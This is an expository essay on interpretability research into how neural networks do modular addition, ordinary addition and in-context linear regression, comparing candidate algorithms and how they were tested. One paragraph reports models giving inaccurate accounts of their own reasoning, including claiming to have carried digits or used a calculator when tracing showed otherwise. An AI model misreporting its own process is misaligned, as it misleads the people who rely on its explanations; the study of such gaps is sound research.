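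These ablations show that the network depends on the circles, but they are weaker evidence about how it combines two points on a circle. The identities in step 2 require multiplying two inputs, which ordinary units can't do directly. Nanda and colleagues thought much of the multiplying happened in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information passes from one position in the input to another.

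### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found networks that seemed to use a different one, the pizza. The pizza method places the numbers on the same kind of circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is inside the circle at about 206 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411 degrees, the same as adding the two angles.

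A network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to compute with units that replace negative totals with zero. One unit outputs *x* when *x* is positive, another outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and the next layer adds the two outputs.

The drawback is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. This multiplies every score by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. All four sums below equal 1 modulo 7, but they give the correct answer different scores:

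| Sum | Clock score for 1 | Pizza score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Both methods still choose 1 each time, since the pizza method shrinks all seven scores by the same factor. But with a score of only 0.22, a small amount of noise could change the answer. If two points are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on a 12-hour clock, their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero.

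Zhong and colleagues used these differences to compare two networks that both added perfectly modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they had fixed attention so that it treated both numbers equally. They expected the fixed-attention network to use the pizza, and tested this in three ways:

- **Scores.** In the fixed-attention network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. In the standard network it didn't.
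- **Small changes to the inputs.** If a network averages two points, moving either one slightly should have the same effect on the output. On a measure of this symmetry, the fixed-attention network scored 99% and the standard one 33%.
- **Removing circles.** With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the standard network got 100%.

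Removing circles was the most demanding test, because the pizza method predicts which sums the network should then get wrong. Zhong and colleagues also isolated the circles in the fixed-attention network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. If they had tried only the clock formula, 75% might have looked like a reasonable fit.

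Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between these two extremes. Networks with stronger attention were more likely to use the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched to it only at higher attention strengths. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly had clearly circular representations, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The cut-off was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. In others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers had no candidate algorithm for those.

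### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one abstract algorithm. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by solving two smaller problems, one modulo 7 and one modulo 13.

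A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way, but the circles group numbers in a similar way. At frequency 17, the neighbours of 20 on the circle are 13 and 27, because 7 × 17 is one more than twice 59. A unit that responds strongly to 20 will therefore also respond strongly to 6, 13, 27 and 34. At frequency 3, it will also respond strongly to 39, 0, 40 and 1, so the two lists share only 20. McCracken and colleagues call each of these groups an approximate coset.

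They proved that a network needs few frequencies if it works like this. For addition modulo 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of the top score. If the modulus is ten times larger, six frequencies are enough for the same guarantee. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact remainders.

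Whether clocks and pizzas are one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify. They aren't strongly equivalent in Buller's sense, because their intermediate states don't match one to one. With one frequency, the clock reaches the same point for 4 + 4 and 2 + 6, while the pizza reaches a point on the edge of the circle for 4 + 4 and one near the centre for 2 + 6. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to programs that run the same search but store their data differently. Such programs still visit the same items in the same order, so the comparison makes clocks and pizzas seem more alike than they are.

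The approximate theorem is better understood as a description of a family of algorithms than as a computational-level solution in Marr's sense, which is what the paper's appendix calls it. The computational-level description "add modulo 59" also fits a lookup table, which the theorem does not describe. Researchers can use the theorem to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will have, but not which sums will fail if someone removes a circle.

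Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that networks don't naturally learn the clock. They reanalysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found that the inputs to the supposed clock's hidden units formed a filled disc, like the pizza's. They also trained 703 networks of each design, and the units' preferred inputs were distributed almost identically in the standard and fixed-attention networks.

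This is good evidence that the two designs use similar representations at that stage, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm throughout. The paper's own tables list the difference between the two designs on the symmetry measure as "very strong". The new results also don't explain why removing circles affected Zhong's two networks so differently. The appendix suggests a compromise in which attention does a little multiplying and a few units respond directly to *a* + *b*. If so, the standard network may use a version of the pizza algorithm with its main weakness partly corrected.

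### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Language models learn ordinary addition from general training text. Researchers have proposed several algorithms the models might use to add small numbers in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models such as Llama-3-8B use a "bag of heuristics", in which each important unit recognises a simple pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the types of unit, including those that respond to a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two identical inputs. It also notes that removing the arithmetic units badly damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities mostly unaffected.

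For 36 + 59, one unit might raise the scores of answers from 90 to 99 and another the scores of answers ending in 5, so that only 95 is raised by both. Combining units in this way is an algorithm in Marr's sense, because it specifies representations and steps, even though Nikankin and colleagues titled their paper "Arithmetic Without Algorithms". But it can be hard to say what a single unit does. They classified one unit both as raising answers with the digit pattern 005 and as raising answers from 4 to 6. Three of the ten numbers whose scores it raises most are ways of writing 5, but the others include 948, 891 and 349, which fit neither description.

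Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed an algorithm closer to the clock in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that each represents a number as a point on a helix. One direction tracks the number's size, while circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 track its remainders. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the helix plays a causal role in addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal state with a fitted helix, the replacement kept much of the original state's effect.

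*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. It describes two parallel paths. One estimates the total at around 92, and the other uses only the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. The tracing used a simplified stand-in for the model, so the account depends partly on how closely the stand-in matches the model.

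These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A unit that favours answers ending in 5 could at once be one of Nikankin's heuristics, take its input from Kantamneni and Tegmark's period-10 circle, and belong to Anthropic's last-digit path. A unit that favours answers in the nineties could use the size direction of the helix. Rotating the period-10 circle by a tenth of a turn might change the last digit of every answer, which would support the helix without ruling out the heuristics.

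Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the total is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4. The first two facts already determine the last digit exactly, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because 2 and 5 have no common factor. Someone who knew that models write numbers in base ten could have guessed the periods 2, 5 and 10 in advance. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that parallel computations like these give an unambiguous answer only in combination.

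### What the model says it did

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way in writing, but the tracing showed a different method. Nisbett and Wilson's students made a similar mistake when they gave plausible reasons for saying "Tide". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a harder problem where the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the tracing indicated that it had guessed.

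The model's explanation still describes a candidate algorithm, and an interchange intervention could test it. An experimenter runs 36 + 51, where 6 + 1 gives 7 with no carry, and copies the state of the last-digit step into the run on 36 + 59. If the model carries, the tens lose their extra 1 and the answer should be 87. If it instead has two separate paths, and the rough one narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, that range stays the same and the answer should be 97.

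Longer sums may work differently. *Close enough?* describes a model of ten-digit addition in which an internal carry signal varies continuously, and noise sometimes pushes it across the boundary between two digits, making a digit wrong by one. Studying only two-digit sums therefore isn't enough to conclude that language models never carry.

### When the obvious candidate is right

Counting forward from a month requires addition modulo 12. Six months after August is February because 8 + 6 is 14, and 14 − 12 is 2. A language model could use a separate circle of months for this, much as the small networks do.

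*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days, months and hours in two steps. It first adds in base ten, using the same circuit as for ordinary sums, and then converts the total to a period of 7 for days, 12 for months or 24 for hours. The study traced the circuit to just 28 units. The two-step method is close to the add-and-subtract procedure that fails as a description of Nanda's network, although the study examined the conversion in less detail than the addition.

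The function has the same form in both cases, but the systems have different resources. Nanda's network saw only arbitrary symbols and modular sums, whereas Llama had already learned decimal addition from its training text and could reuse it. Researchers could have predicted this difference from a task analysis, but only if it covered the information and skills each system already had as well as the function.

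How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it learns to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and compared different ways of writing the answer. If an answer takes up several tokens of three digits each, the model has to work out each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations appear. For 700 + 650, the last token is 350, the remainder when 1,350 is divided by 1,000. If the whole answer fits into one token, several strategies work equally well, and whether circles appear depends unpredictably on the optimiser, the rule used to adjust the weights during training. An investigator can therefore predict circles from the answer format in the multi-token case, but has to look inside each trained model in the single-token case.

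## Proposing and testing algorithms for learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and ends with "chien". A language model can continue with "dog", although its weights don't change while it reads the prompt. Researchers found that networks can also fit lines to data this way. People were fitting lines long before neural networks existed, so researchers could borrow candidate algorithms from statistics and optimisation.

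Translation is a poor test case because a language model has already seen a lot of French and may only need to recognise the task. Garg and colleagues used linear regression instead. Each prompt contains several pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of numbers and *y* is a weighted sum of them. The prompt ends with a query, a new *x* whose *y* the network has to predict. Every prompt uses a new random set of coefficients (the multipliers in the sum), so the network has to work them out, or do something equivalent, while its own weights stay fixed.

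### Five candidates and two prompts

Researchers had at least five candidate algorithms:

- Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The network could take one step or several.
- Least squares directly calculates the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, *w* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*. Each row of *X* is one example's input, and *y* lists the outputs. If many sets of coefficients fit equally well, the usual version picks the smallest.
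- Ridge regression also penalises large coefficients, which helps when the outputs are noisy. It adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry of *X*ᵀ*X*.
- Second-order methods take account of how sharply the error curves in each direction, so they need fewer steps than gradient descent. Iterative Newton, for example, keeps improving an estimate of the inverse matrix in the least-squares formula.
- Bayesian averaging considers every possible set of coefficients and averages their answers, weighted by posterior probability.

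Some pairs of these algorithms always give the same answers. For example, if the coefficients and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, Bayesian averaging is the same function as ridge regression with a suitable λ. Other pairs give the same answers only when the examples are badly chosen.

Suppose a prompt contains (1, 0) with output 2 and (0, 1) with output −1, and the query is (1, 1). A gradient step of size 1 from zero multiplies each input by its output and adds the results, which gives the coefficients (2, −1). Least squares gives the same coefficients, so both methods predict 1. If the second example is instead (1, 1) with output 1, the gradient step gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1) and predicts 4 for the same query, while least squares still gives (2, −1) and predicts 1.

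| Candidate | Answer to the first prompt | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many small gradient steps, or many rounds of Newton | 1 | 1 |

The gradient step fails on the second prompt because the two inputs overlap and it counts the overlap twice. It even gets a query wrong when the answer is in the prompt. Together, the two prompts distinguish the first three candidates. No prompt can distinguish least squares from a method that has converged on the same coefficients, so an investigator has to look at the intermediate steps to tell them apart.

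### A gradient step made of attention

Attention updates each position in a transformer by comparing it with other positions, giving each of them a score, and adding up information from them in proportion to their scores. Before adding, standard attention applies a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to 1, but linear attention skips this step.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which one linear-attention layer takes a gradient step. The score for each example is the dot product of its input with the query, and the information it contributes is its output. In the second prompt, the dot products with (1, 1) are 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the layer answers 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, just like the gradient step. This works for any data, because

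(Σ *yᵢxᵢ*) · *x*(query) = Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *x*(query))

But the two sides of this equation describe different steps. Gradient descent works out the coefficients (3, 1) and then applies them to the query. The attention layer adds up the known outputs, weighted by how similar each input is to the query, without ever computing (3, 1). Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues accept both descriptions of a single layer but consider kernel smoothing too limited for deeper networks.

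In a deeper network, each layer also replaces every example's output with the error that remains. With steps of size ½, the first layer gives an answer of 2 on the second prompt and leaves errors of 0.5 and −1. The second layer uses these errors as the new outputs and adds ½ × (0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2) = −0.75, so the answer becomes 1.25, exactly what two steps of gradient descent would give.

### Matching least squares

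Garg and colleagues began their 2022 experiments by examining the outputs of a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 coefficients. Given 20 examples, least squares makes no error, while the network's average squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02. With 40 examples, the network's error fell to 0.0006. The network had seen 32 million sets of coefficients during training, but even the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2, so the network couldn't have been relying on a remembered set.

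One of the simpler methods in the comparison averaged *y* × *x* over the examples, which is a single gradient step from zero with a particular step size. It did far worse than the network, which already counted against a single gradient step as an explanation of a full-sized transformer. But the result did not rule out any method that arrives at the least-squares solution.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, made the comparison harder by including prompts with fewer examples than coefficients. If the only example is (1, 1) with output 2, the coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit it, but they predict 1 and 2 for the query (1, 0). Least squares picks (1, 1), which has the smaller sum of squares. On problems without noise, a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares, and much less well with ridge regression or a single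 gradient step. The best-matching algorithm changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data, and large networks behaved like Bayesian averaging.

Akyürek and colleagues reasonably placed this comparison at Marr's computational level, since it measures whether answers agree, regardless of how the network computes them. They also looked for intermediate quantities that regression algorithms use, and could decode the coefficients and some of the sums of products from the network's later layers. But the decoding was nonlinear, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough decoder can do the calculation itself.

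### One trained layer

von Oswald and colleagues had much stronger evidence, though for a much simpler network. They trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples and compared it with their hand-built one. The two made almost identical predictions. When the inputs were larger than in training, both got worse in the same way, so they also matched in their errors. Applied 50 times in a row with smaller steps, the trained layer reduced the error just as gradient descent did. After a correction for scale, the trained weights themselves matched the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well.

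The match is very close, but the architecture allowed few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a gradient step is the best that one layer of linear attention can do on this task, so any layer that trained well would have learned to do it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to deeper networks, which have more ways to solve the problem.

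Real prompts also put *x* and *y* at separate positions, while the hand-built layer needs them together. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, and it matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before its performance jumped, the first layer became sensitive to the next position in the prompt. This suggests that the first layer copies each *y* next to its *x* and the second performs the gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax.

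### Faster than gradient descent

Deeper linear-attention networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched their performance with a variant of gradient descent called GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs from *x* to (*I* − γ*X*ᵀ*X*)*x*.

The second prompt shows why this helps. With γ = ¼, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (0.5, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), which are at right angles, so they no longer overlap. If one layer makes this change, the next can reach the least-squares answer of 1 in a single gradient step of size 3.2. But the added flexibility makes the match with trained networks less impressive. For a five-layer network, the match involved tuning ten extra numbers, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights no longer worked with the simple correction.

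Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that standard transformers use something closer to Iterative Newton. Newton's rule for improving an estimate *M* of the inverse of *S* = *X*ᵀ*X* is

*M*(new) = 2*M* − *MSM*

Take a single example with *x* = 2 and *y* = 4, so that *S* is 4 and the correct coefficient is 2. With a step size of 0.1 for gradient descent and a first guess of 0.1 for the inverse, the estimates are:

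| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2nd | 1.280 | 1.280 |
| 3rd | 1.568 | 1.741 |
| 4th | 1.741 | 1.966 |
| 5th | 1.844 | 1.999 |

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error, measured as a proportion of the answer, by 0.6, while each step of Newton's method squares it. Newton's estimates are therefore the same as the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th estimates from gradient descent. Either method could have produced any one of these estimates, so the evidence has to come from how fast the estimates improve.

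Fu and colleagues measured this by training a separate readout for each layer of a transformer. The answers improved from layer to layer at about the same rate as Newton's method, and each middle layer made roughly as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformer also performed well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than others, which slows gradient descent badly but hardly affects Newton's method.

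This is like using response times, with layers in place of seconds, and it has the same weakness. It rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but not another method that improves equally fast. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run one Newton round per layer, apart from a few extra layers. Their trained network made about three rounds' worth of progress per layer, so it can't have been using the procedure in their proof. They later added that Max Vladymyrov and others had found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method. Whether such a network "runs gradient descent" therefore depends partly on how much the method can be changed and still be called gradient descent.

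### What can be built and what training finds

Other researchers have continued to add candidate algorithms. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that two layers of linear attention can carry out one Newton step for inverting a matrix. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) works with the least-squares formula itself. It summarizes earlier studies as finding that networks basically use gradient descent, which is easy to implement with attention because attention multiplies inputs together. That summary doesn't fit Fu's results. The least-squares formula is harder for attention because it requires division, but *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows how to compute it with masked linear attention, in which each position can use only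 earlier ones.

*Context Collapse* (2026) shows that multi-layer linear transformers carry out preconditioned gradient descent, which scales its steps differently in different directions, if their weights satisfy a sparsity constraint. A trained network may not satisfy this constraint. Constructions like these show that an architecture can implement an algorithm, but only experiments on trained networks can show that training produces it.

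Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected more broadly that showing some transformer can run gradient descent on some task does not show that language models do. The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression prompts, while language models learn from ordinary text and develop in-context learning in the process.

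They gave several reasons for doubt. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of von Oswald's hand-built matrices would be zero, but real models have far fewer entries near zero. The hand-built layer also needs a step size that depends on the number of examples, and nothing explains how the model would know that number. Batch gradient descent ignores the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's answers depended on that order in a news-classification task.

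The argument from zeros is the weakest, because a network that stored the same inputs in rotated coordinates could do the same calculation with hardly any zeros. The argument from order is better, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent that takes one example at a time. If each step removes the whole error on the current example, this method answers 1 on the second prompt when (1, 0) comes first and 2.5 when (1, 1) comes first. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B directly with training by gradient descent, and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

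### Predicting when a network memorises

The best algorithm also depends on the problems a network trains on. When Garg and colleagues trained a network on problems where only three of the 20 coefficients were non-zero, it beat least squares and did about as well as Lasso, a method designed for such problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the training distribution's effect on the algorithm as a general pattern.

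In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predicted part of this dependence using rational analysis, the method Anderson developed for human memory. They trained transformers on a fixed number *D* of tasks (in the regression version, each task has its own coefficients) and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every prompt comes from one of the *D* training tasks. The generalising predictor assumes that a prompt could come from any task in the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. For regression, the generalising predictor is ridge regression.

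Suppose there are two training tasks, with coefficients (2, −1) and (2, 3), and the prompt contains only the input (1, 0) with output 2. Both tasks fit this example. For the query (1, 1), they give 1 and 5, so the memorising predictor outputs their average, 3. The generalising predictor estimates the first coefficient from the example, which contains no information about the second. It therefore uses the prior mean, 0, for the second coefficient and outputs approximately 2 if there is almost no noise.

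The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training tasks but has to store all of them. Wurgaft and colleagues expressed this trade-off as the log odds that the network behaves like the memorising predictor after *N* training steps:

log odds = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in accuracy, and Δ*K* is its extra complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, then raised the estimate to a power β because a predictor's complexity for a network may differ from its compressed size. The predicted output is an average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by these odds.

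Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, γΔ*L* is 0.1 and Δ*K* is 10. After 2,500 steps, the log odds are 5 − 10 = −5, so the memorising predictor gets less than 1% of the weight. It gets half after 10,000 steps and more than 99% after 22,500. If more tasks double Δ*K*, the halfway point moves to 40,000 steps, four times as long. This explains why a network can generalise early in training and stop doing so later, and why a greater variety of tasks delays the change.

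Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the network's outputs at some combinations of *N* and *D*, then used them to predict its outputs at the rest. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance across many configurations. It did about as well when the task was to guess the contents of an urn from the balls drawn, and its average agreement with the network in a classification task was 0.92. They also confirmed that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

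The model has three adjustable numbers, so this is a better test than many Bayesian models of people have passed. The two predictors come from the training data and could not be adjusted to suit the results. The power β is less well supported, and the authors call their assumption about how program length relates to complexity in a transformer a crucial limitation.

### Behaviour and steps

Wurgaft and colleagues made these predictions without using the network's weights, so the fit is evidence about what the network computes, but it does not establish which steps the network uses. A network that matches the generalising predictor could invert a matrix, take many gradient steps or use Newton's method. Ku and colleagues note that a Bayesian model can be useful even when a system only roughly approximates it, because the differences between the model and the system show what needs explaining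 at other levels.

More than one algorithm could also produce the weighted average. If the memorising predictor answers 3, the other predictor answers 2 and the network answers 2.7, the network might run both procedures and mix the results, as Nanda's network contained both a lookup table and the circle method for a while. It might also run a single procedure that gives extra weight to familiar tasks. Prompts from unfamiliar tasks could help separate these possibilities. A fixed mixture would keep giving the memorising predictor 70% of the weight, while a network that used the examples to estimate whether the task was familiar would give it less and less. The published analysis covers only prompts from the training tasks.

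An interchange intervention could test directly whether a network takes gradient steps. A two-layer network might answer 1.25 on the second prompt, as two gradient steps of size ½ would. We could run it again with the first example's output changed from 2 to 0, then copy the second example's state after the first layer from this new run into the original run. The second example is (1, 1) with output 1 in both runs, but after one gradient step its remaining error would be 0 in the new run and −1 in the original. If the network takes gradient steps, its answer in the original run should change to 2.25. If the copied state holds only the example itself, the answer should stay at 1.25.
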